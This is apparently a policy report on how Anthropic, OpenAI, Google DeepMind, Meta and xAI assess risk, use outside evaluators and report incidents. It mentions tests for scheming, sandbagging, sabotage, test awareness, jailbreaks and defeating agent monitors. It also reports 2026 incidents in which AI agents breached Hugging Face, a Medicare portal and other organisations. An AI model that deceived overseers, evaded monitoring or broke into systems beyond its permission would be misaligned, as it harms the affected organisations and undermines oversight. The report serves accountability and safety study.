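Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the level at which its framework treats a capability as critical, to give early warning. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for manipulation in an experiment with human participants. The odds that the model changed a participant's belief were up to 3.6 times those of a non-AI comparison. Google DeepMind judged this to be below the alert threshold because the previous model had done equally well.

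OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk category, but the April 2025 version dropped it. This matters for scoring because the survey's examples of dangerous capabilities included the ability to manipulate.

xAI's card has the least to it. On its own tests, Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than before, and no threshold or decision depended on the result. One reviewer for the safety index described "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment.

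Elicitation makes scores hard to compare even when two companies use the same test. Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a hacking challenge on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 72% in 12 attempts and 96% in 30. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts on its hacking challenges, and Meta reported results for anywhere from one to 30. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a set of 35 challenges on a single attempt, which is a much stronger result than solving 96% in 30 attempts. Allowing more attempts better measures what a patient attacker could do, though single-attempt results are a better measure of the model's reliability.

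The tests also differ in how well developers compare the results with human ability. OpenAI wrote three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols and gave them to 12 people with PhDs. The expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%, which helps readers interpret a model's score even if they don't know the test. Google DeepMind measured AI research skills against human-written solutions, but left out two of the benchmark's seven tasks because they required internet access.

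### Before training, after release and between versions

Developers do most of their testing shortly before a release. The main exception is Anthropic's Risk Reports, which cover several models at once, including some already in use. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 recorded that the company considered the alignment risk from Fable 5 to be "very low". By September, Anthropic described its overall alignment risk as "low", citing its August Risk Report, a change that a fixed assessment at launch would have missed.

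OpenAI has also added results after a release. On 22 September, 19 days after launching Astra, it added the model's results on updated alignment tests to the system card, according to the card's change log (OpenAI, 2026). A week later it added an appendix on "dots", a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

Developers now usually test updated models separately. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) has separate sections on policy compliance and evaluations even for Claude Opus 4.1, a minor update. Assessments of later updates relied heavily on comparisons with the developer's other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro again in each risk area but referred readers to the previous model's report for much of the detail. It also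 changed the model after the final round of safety tests and described the changes, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the versions they had tested.

Risk assessment before training is the practice with the least evidence of adoption. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues could not find any public information about it, and still no developer appears to publish an assessment made before a training run. In the Seoul commitments, all five developers promised to assess risks across the AI lifecycle, but before and during training only "as appropriate", which is too loose for a level 1. Anthropic monitors risks during training, but that is too late to influence the decision to start.

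Developers published some system cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 without a card, then published one for its update, Grok 4.1, in November 2025. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows a shorter delay, with a separate report on sabotage risk published on 10 February, days after the card.

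California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Releasing Grok 4 without a model card would probably break California law today. The New York and Illinois laws contain the same requirement.

### Internal deployment

A model can cause harm before any customer has access to it. Developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, often with more permissions and fewer filters than the public version has. A misaligned model would have its best opportunity there to sabotage safety research or copy itself elsewhere. Anthropic's analysis of Opus 4.7 listed eight routes to catastrophic harm from misalignment, and general release accounted for only two of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August likewise treats catastrophic harm from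 external use as unlikely compared with harm from internal use. If that is right, the practice rated lowest of these seven in the survey covers the stage at which misalignment is most dangerous.

California's SB 53 requires developers' published frameworks to cover models used only internally. It also requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries aren't public, and developers don't have to publish a risk assessment until they deploy a model, which may be long after internal use began.

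Company practice has changed too, most visibly at Anthropic. Its August report describes a review before internal deployment, how the company monitors its staff's use of models, and which actions it blocks. The report also notes its coverage of unreleased models. Google DeepMind has added internal deployment to its framework, and outside testers checked whether Gemini would sabotage research in scenarios that mimicked the company's internal work. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on samples of its coding agents' internal traffic and found no evidence that the model could sabotage research or escape from the company's systems.

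OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". It was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use, so the others may do no better. The institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks before broad internal use begins. It leaves internal deployment out of its indicator on dangerous capability tests because companies disclose too little.

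### Saturated tests and missing trials

A dangerous capability test is most informative when the model fails it. A model that cannot do a simplified version of a dangerous task probably cannot do the real one. Once a model solves nearly every task, the test can no longer distinguish a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Anthropic acknowledged that its models had saturated nearly all of its hacking challenges and said it was looking for new measures.

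The same problem affected Anthropic's tests of autonomous research. METR pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the company's February 2026 judgement depended mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, because the model had saturated most of the tests. In July, the blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the company was still "going on vibes".

Anthropic has stopped relying on individual tasks. It tracks whether its models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks are rising faster than before, and whether AI caused the acceleration. The official responsible for its scaling policy then makes a judgement based on daily use of the model. These methods don't saturate the way individual tasks do, but outsiders cannot easily check them, and staff who are used to fast progress may be slow to notice a change. Outside tests such as METR's partly compensate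 for these weaknesses.

Comparing each model with the last creates another weakness. Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Opus 5.5 largely because it resembled Mythos 5.1, so any mistake about Mythos 5.1 would carry over to Opus 5.5. thezvi accepts this reasoning for similar models, provided that someone has checked whether a cheaper and faster model poses a different risk.

None of the five ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model in the index. In such a trial, some participants attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it, to measure how much the model adds. Anthropic had run them for Opus 4.6, and OpenAI had not reported a randomised one since GPT-5. Google DeepMind cited a randomised laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories that included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. It called the gap between model tests and real-world risk an "open question", because written tests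 poorly capture practical laboratory knowledge. However, trials are slow, and a developer may release a newer model before the results are in.

Tests may also miss dangers that nobody thought to list. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and one index reviewer objected to an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities". In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi thought OpenAI's tests were thin enough to miss a new dangerous capability, while two of the index's reviewers singled OpenAI out for the broadest coverage. OpenAI rightly treats its capability scores as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low score offers limited reassurance.

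Developers can also change their thresholds. The threshold in Anthropic's policy used to be whether a model could significantly help people trying to make new chemical or biological weapons. In version 3.3, it is whether the model can functionally substitute for scarce, world-leading human experts. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, argues convincingly that the new threshold is harder to reach, since a model could greatly help a weapons project without replacing its best scientist. Anthropic described the change as a clarification in the system card but as a revision in the policy.

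Finally, a model might recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic lists this as a limitation in its August report and accepts that such awareness may be more common than it believes. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, "though it still has limits".

### Adoption levels

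No developer gets a 3 for running its own assessments, because the index found that almost no company had arranged a genuinely independent review of those assessments. Tests that outsiders design and run count toward external testing, a separate practice. Publication is easier to confirm because anyone can read the documents.

Two scores are marked "weakened", Anthropic's for the harder CB-2 threshold and OpenAI's for dropping persuasion. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI score 1 on internal deployment on the assumption that their frameworks comply with California law. Meta's 0 on updates may be a poor guide to its intentions, since the evidence in the index concerns a new model.

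| Practice | Endorsement mean | Position in 2023 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 1.90 | Labs already did this extensively | 2, weakened | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Four publish a risk judgement with their tests; xAI's card has none |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.88 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were working on them | 2 | 2, weakened | 2 | 2 | 2 | All report tests; xAI's are narrow |
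| Post-deployment evaluations | 1.73 | No public statements found | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Anthropic reassesses models in Risk Reports; OpenAI reran alignment tests on Astra; the rest have the Seoul promise |
| Pre-training risk assessment | 1.65 | No public information found | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The Seoul promise applies only "as appropriate" |
| Publishing internal risk assessments | 1.43 | Not recorded | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | The index cites published assessments from four; xAI gives scores without a justification |
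| Treating updates like new models | 1.14 | Not recorded | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Four tested updated models again; no example from Meta |
| Treating internal deployments like external ones | 0.97 | Not recorded | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Anthropic describes a review before internal use; OpenAI's outside tests finished after broad internal use |

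## External testing and audits

A developer that tests its own model picks the tests, interprets the results and earns money from the release. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues wanted outsiders involved at several points. Third-party model audits (1.80) and external red teaming (1.76) were among their top choices. They also supported outside scrutiny that grows with a model's capability (1.58), bug bounties (1.50), publishing the results of outside scrutiny (1.42), third-party audits of a lab's governance (1.34) and API access for independent researchers (1.22). Letting rival labs examine a model before release scored only 0.72, and 17.9% of respondents to that item answered "I don't know".

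### Tests, evaluations and audits

Companies and journalists use "test", "evaluation" and "audit" almost interchangeably, but the arrangements these words describe differ in who chooses the questions, what outsiders can see, who pays and who may publish. The table shows a typical case of each.

| | Commissioned test | Independent evaluation | Audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the questions | The developer | The outside team | A law or standard that already exists |
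| What outsiders can see | The model | The model, often with fewer safeguards, and sometimes its reasoning | Records, staff and internal systems as well |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer, a government or the evaluator's own funders | Usually the audited company, under rules on independence |
| Who may publish | The developer | The evaluator, often after the developer has reviewed the text | The auditor, to a fixed audience such as a board or regulator |

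Few outside assessments of frontier models meet the definition of an audit in the last column. AI safety has few agreed rules to check against, whereas accountants check a company's books against rules that neither they nor the company wrote. The survey did not define "audit" this strictly, so the scores at the end of this section count as an audit any assessment of a model by an outside body against stated criteria.

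Real arrangements also combine features from different columns of the table. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of biology experts who tried out a helpful-only version of GPT-5 and rated how much it would help a novice and an expert like themselves. OpenAI set the questions, but the experts invented their own scenarios. In other cases, outside teams use their own methods and reach their own conclusions, which counts as independent evaluation in the table.

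OpenAI came closest to an audit with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published in 2025. Anyone could retrain the model to be dangerous, so OpenAI first did this itself to see how dangerous it could become. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI showed outside reviewers its methods and results over several weeks and asked for criticism. It changed the experiment in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The reviewers judged OpenAI's evidence, as auditors do, but OpenAI decided which criticisms to accept.

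### Outside tests of GPT-5.5

OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 questionnaire give an unusually full account of how outside teams tested GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI gave the teams early versions of the model as well as launch candidates. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested whether the model would scheme against its developers or deliberately underperform on tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested its biological capabilities, and Irregular, a security company, tested its hacking capabilities. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, tested both kinds of capability and the model's safeguards. Gray Swan and FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many different requests.

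The outsiders could use a helpful-only model, and those who needed to could read its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The UK institute also saw the design of the system that monitors users, the reasoning of the monitoring models, the content policy for biology and prototypes of the safeguards, which helped it find weaknesses faster than an ordinary attacker could. None of the companies that answered the question reported letting an evaluator retrain the model or directly access its internal workings, the two deepest kinds of access on the questionnaire.

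The longest continuous access any evaluator had to GPT-5.5 lasted between two and three weeks. OpenAI capped evaluators' queries, but at a higher limit than ordinary customers get. Two to three weeks is enough time to run an existing set of tests, though probably not to design new ones for a model that behaves unexpectedly.

GPT-5.5's system card included excerpts of the evaluators' results. OpenAI either wrote the excerpts or agreed on them with the evaluators, and it had the final say over them. OpenAI decided the overall risk ratings itself.

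METR received early access to GPT-5.5 but did not evaluate it directly. OpenAI attributed this to METR's limited capacity and to a longer joint project on AI research and loss of control. So outside testing can fall short even when a developer is willing, because few organisations can do it.

### What evaluators may publish

METR evaluated the earlier GPT-5 and published its own report. It estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and concluded that a catastrophe through automated AI research or loss of control was unlikely. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, but METR said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone.

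OpenAI's contracts would have allowed it to insist on more than it did. The excerpts it published in November 2025 require evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything, and define the outputs of an unreleased model, and any work based on them, as OpenAI's confidential information. An evaluator who dislikes these terms can repeat the tests on the public model after release and publish freely, but the results then come too late to influence the release.

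Other developers gave the index less detail. Anthropic lets evaluators publish after a review and possible redactions, and also writes its own summaries. Google DeepMind publishes only its own high-level summary and has the final say over it. Meta gave no answer on publication, and xAI did not answer the questionnaire.

The most critical outside assessment so far is METR's updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR found that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought that Anthropic's staff survey showed little about the overall risk, and objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

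One reviewer for the 2026 index described Anthropic as having a "minimal external footprint", but METR's *Featured Research* lists four reviews of the company between October 2025 and May 2026, including an attempt to defeat the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. The two can be reconciled because the index question was about who had tested the flagship model before its release, while METR had mostly examined Anthropic's reports and monitoring. In its answer, Anthropic named only the UK institute, for cyber testing, and referred readers to its system cards for the rest. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR also examined the model itself.

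METR ran a broader exercise in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read their chains of thought and see unpublished evidence on how the companies control AI agents. METR wanted to know whether agents inside an AI company had the ability, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately. It gave each company a private report before publishing a joint one. The companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. xAI did not take part.

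### Governments, rivals and the public

Government institutes have tested models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the US institute, now CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Government institutes don't need the developers' money, which removes one conflict of interest, but they often publish less. OpenAI told the index that CAISI and the UK institute sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private. The UK institute has published some of its work independently.

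In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic's reason was that no single research team can think of every scenario worth testing. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned overall than its own Claude Opus 4, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test for made-up facts, while its own reasoning models refused less often but got more answers wrong.

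Anthropic published a result favourable to a competitor, which counts in the exercise's favour. However, both companies tested models that were already on sale, while the survey asked about scrutiny before deployment. When testing happens after release, a rival can't spot a problem in time to stop the launch. It also avoids the main commercial objection, that a rival would learn about an unreleased product.

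Bug bounties open testing to many more people. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten dangerous biology questions. This is closer to the survey's statement on bounties than an ordinary security bounty is, because the statement covered dangerous capabilities as well as software flaws. The index credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks, and lists bounty programmes among the strengths of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

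The survey's statement on researcher access was limited to letting independent researchers use deployed models through an API. Most developers sell that access to anyone. Researchers have more trouble with the cost, terms that forbid the tests they want to run, and models that refuse their requests. METR confirms that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access to their models and free use of them, but a well-known evaluator can get these more easily than an unknown academic could.

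### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much deeper access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, meaning outside experts who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to do the same. Neither pledge covered Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

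The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one of the seven principles OpenAI set out on 22 September was time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing sources, that as late as 5 October both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, although both had promised editorial freedom. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that it kept a right to approve reports only for evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

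Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic seems to agree in principle, since Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that it wants evaluators who don't depend on it financially or operationally. That is hard to reconcile with choosing Accenture.

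METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, comes much closer to the pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague, and it can't veto METR's findings.

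Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can criticise in public. METR is in the third tier, with similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

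OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Their terms vary widely, as the table shows.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Limits on access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
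| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI pre-approves staff contacts and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A few models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Nothing on models that are only used internally; the full version goes to a board committee |
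| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Records and model versions from that run | Not specified in OpenAI's summary |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", without detail | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which might show what staff are worried about. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak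 to other staff, and that it expects these relationships to deepen.

The projects may still be useful. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approved of the choice of organisations but argued that OpenAI had not kept its promise. He also noted that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. That requires an audit, which model testing cannot replace. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the company's control over access more harshly, though the magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.

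Staff also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may be more careful about what they tell outsiders. Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

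### Independence and confidentiality

Reviewers for the 2026 index found almost no genuinely independent review of safety evaluations. They were concerned about payments from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and about other companies' limited disclosure of their ties to evaluators and of publication rights.

The questionnaire asked about testers with no financial or governance ties to the developer. OpenAI answered yes, but it listed only two of the seven organisations that tested GPT-5.5, both government institutes, as having no financial ties. Meta's list included Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a 49% stake in 2025.

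Developers defend paying evaluators on the grounds that the field is small and needs stable funding. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and neither it nor Google DeepMind makes payment depend on the results. Free access to a model gives evaluators even less incentive to favour the developer, since they mostly use it for the evaluation itself. These points are a reasonable defence against the charge of buying a particular verdict, but an evaluator that wants to be hired for the next model still has a reason to please the company.

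METR refuses payment for its evaluations but still needs developers to give it access, so dependence on access is harder to remove than dependence on money. In at least one encouraging case, METR published criticism of Anthropic's Risk Report in May, and in October Anthropic still gave it the deepest access of any evaluator.

The companies' stronger argument is that an evaluator who works with several developers could carry secrets from one to another, which is why Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR by default. Some details would also help attackers if they leaked. Reuters' sources described proposals to have lab employees watch embedded evaluators at work and to ban evaluators from working inside two labs at once.

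Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks without giving up access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information within a small group. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees. A company that expects its next model to earn billions may still find these precautions insufficient.

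The dispute is hardest to settle when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Details of how a company trained a model, for instance, might explain why the model deceives people, but would also help a competitor. Redaction protects the company but prevents readers from checking the conclusion. The best compromise so far is to let evaluators say what they could not see or publish, so that readers can discount a reassuring report that omits important evidence, though the company still chooses the evaluators. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its limits publicly as essential.

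### Audit duties in law

Legislators could take some of these choices away from developers. So far they have done so only in part.

The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed rules on outside testing. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none. After release, they must give outside evaluators free access to the model and may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find, provided the evaluators follow basic rules. Of the five developers, only Meta is outside these rules. The Code doesn't require an outsider to check whether a company has kept to its own framework, only to test its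 models.

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on a new model must state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could arguably comply by saying so. The state's November recommendations would close that gap if they became law.

The annual audits required by Illinois's SB 315 come closest to financial audits, but they don't start until 2028, so nobody can yet judge how demanding they will be. Much will depend on whether the auditors are qualified and independent, which California's AB 1405 tried to address. As introduced in 2025, that bill would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, which would have published information about them and let people report misconduct. A public register would also help with the complaint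 about Accenture, because it makes it easier to notice when an auditor has other business with its client.

The White House accord's call for an outside "auditor or evaluator" is looser, because a company can meet it with model tests alone, without an audit of how it makes decisions. OpenAI has said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

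### Adoption levels

OpenAI and Anthropic score 3 for third-party model audits because METR has published work on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Google DeepMind and Meta score 2 because they name their testers, but only in their own accounts of the testing. xAI scores 1 because it signed the EU Code. It also scores 1 for both red teaming and bug bounties because it promised in the Seoul commitments to use external red teaming and give outsiders incentives to report problems.

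Increasing scrutiny as models become more capable is the hardest practice to score. OpenAI listed five outside organisations for its o3 model in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) and seven for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both since added embedded evaluators. However, the extra scrutiny followed a series of incidents, and no rule ties it to capability. OpenAI's score is not marked "weakened" because the company has not withdrawn Altman's pledge, but the mark would be justified if the longer assessment it plans with Transluce in early 2027 keeps the present limits.

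On governance audits, Anthropic gets a 1 because its framework commits it to an outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. The other four get no points for the accord, because they could satisfy it by using a model evaluator instead of a governance auditor.

| Practice | Endorsement mean | Position in 2023 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
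| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | Labs planned them | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | METR published its work on two developers' models; xAI has only the EU Code commitment |
| External red teaming | 1.76 | OpenAI had used outside red teamers on GPT-4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Apollo Research published its tests of OpenAI's o1; three others name testers themselves |
| Scrutiny that grows with capability | 1.58 | Not recorded | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Two added embedded evaluators in 2026; no firm rule at the others |
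| Bug bounties | 1.50 | OpenAI had one for security flaws | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | The index credits four with programmes; xAI has the Seoul promise |
| Publishing results of external scrutiny | 1.42 | Not recorded | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | METR's 2026 risk report covers four developers |
| Third-party governance audits | 1.34 | A proposal in the literature | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Only Anthropic commits to an outside review of its procedures |
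| Researcher access | 1.22 | Not recorded | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | METR confirms access from all five, though less famous researchers may get less |
| Inter-lab scrutiny | 0.72 | Not recorded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models only after release |

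## Incident reporting and notification

Outside evaluators can test a model only if its developer lets them, and only for a few weeks or months. If something goes wrong at any other time, governments, rival companies and the people affected mostly depend on the developer to tell them.

Respondents to the 2023 survey supported reporting problems after they happen much more strongly than giving notice in advance. Reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other labs scored 1.72. Sharing threat intelligence and information about security incidents with other labs scored 1.49, and nobody disagreed with it. Registering large training runs with a government scored 1.06. Giving notice before deployment, whether to governments, other labs or the parties a model will harm, was among the survey's five least popular practices.

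Some of this gap may come from the wording. Schuett and colleagues deliberately left open which government body should register training runs, and they suspect that respondents were unsure which one was meant. The people "negatively affected" by a general-purpose model are even harder to identify, since it might put a translator out of work or help a fraudster steal from a pensioner. On the item about notifying affected parties, 22.2% answered "I don't know". Civil society respondents supported that item most (1.3, against 0.8 in academia and at the labs), but were neutral on average about labs notifying each other (0.0, against 0.8 in academia and 0.7 at the labs).

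### What a reporting system needs

A reporting system has to define an incident. The survey's phrase "accidents and near misses" is broad because it includes events that could have done harm but didn't. Near misses are useful to know about because they are more common than accidents and often expose the same weaknesses. A narrow definition gives officials fewer trivial reports to read, but they may not learn of a weakness until someone gets hurt.

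An incident reporting rule needs a deadline, and when the clock starts matters as much as how many days the rule allows. If it starts when the developer notices the problem, a company can avoid reporting by never checking its records. Whoever receives the reports needs the power to act on them and enough staff to read them promptly.

Those who report incidents need protection. Employees may fear losing their jobs, and companies worry that what they disclose could become evidence in a lawsuit against them, a concern participants raised at the workshop held alongside the 2023 survey.

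Someone also has to collect incident reports and draw lessons from them, and public databases already do some of this. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. A monitor run by the OECD counted 435 in January 2026 alone. The OECD's count is much higher because it collects news stories automatically, whereas human editors check each entry in the AI Incident Database. Neither is likely to include incidents that companies have not disclosed.

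### The EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all set deadlines for reporting incidents to officials.

| Rules | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model played a part | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
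| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident | California's Office of Emergency Services, and other authorities in urgent cases |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred | New York State |

California has the longest standard deadline and a narrow definition of a reportable incident that would exclude most near misses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described such risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Goodwin's *California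 Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds one case that requires no injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The report is short and gives the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public can also report incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This matters because the developer isn't always the first to notice them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* says the Office of Emergency Services will run a hotline.

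SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but only certain employees qualify, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. These protections don't help companies worried about being sued. Starting in 2027, the state will publish anonymised annual summaries of what it learns, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Anonymity may encourage companies to be candid, but there are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which company a summary describes.

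Alex Bores built on California's law when he wrote New York's, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The main change to incident reporting is a much shorter deadline. New York's law wasn't in force during any of the incidents described below.

The EU Code covers more kinds of harm than SB 53, including cyberattacks that injure nobody, but it still has gaps. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were behind an incident on a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that a wiki full of agents doesn't clearly fit the Code's categories of security breach or serious harm. It also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and said nothing.

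### Three incidents in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data, and separately a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests. The main dates were these:

- From April: Anthropic's models breach the three organisations.
- 18 June: an OpenAI agent gets into the Medicare portal.
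- 9 to 13 July: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face tells the public about the intrusion, and OpenAI acknowledges its role later that month.
- 30 July: Anthropic tells the public about its three breaches.
- 12 August: OpenAI's security team has recorded the Medicare incident by this date.
- 26 August: OpenAI publishes its account of the Hugging Face attack.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails the Australian agency that runs the portal.
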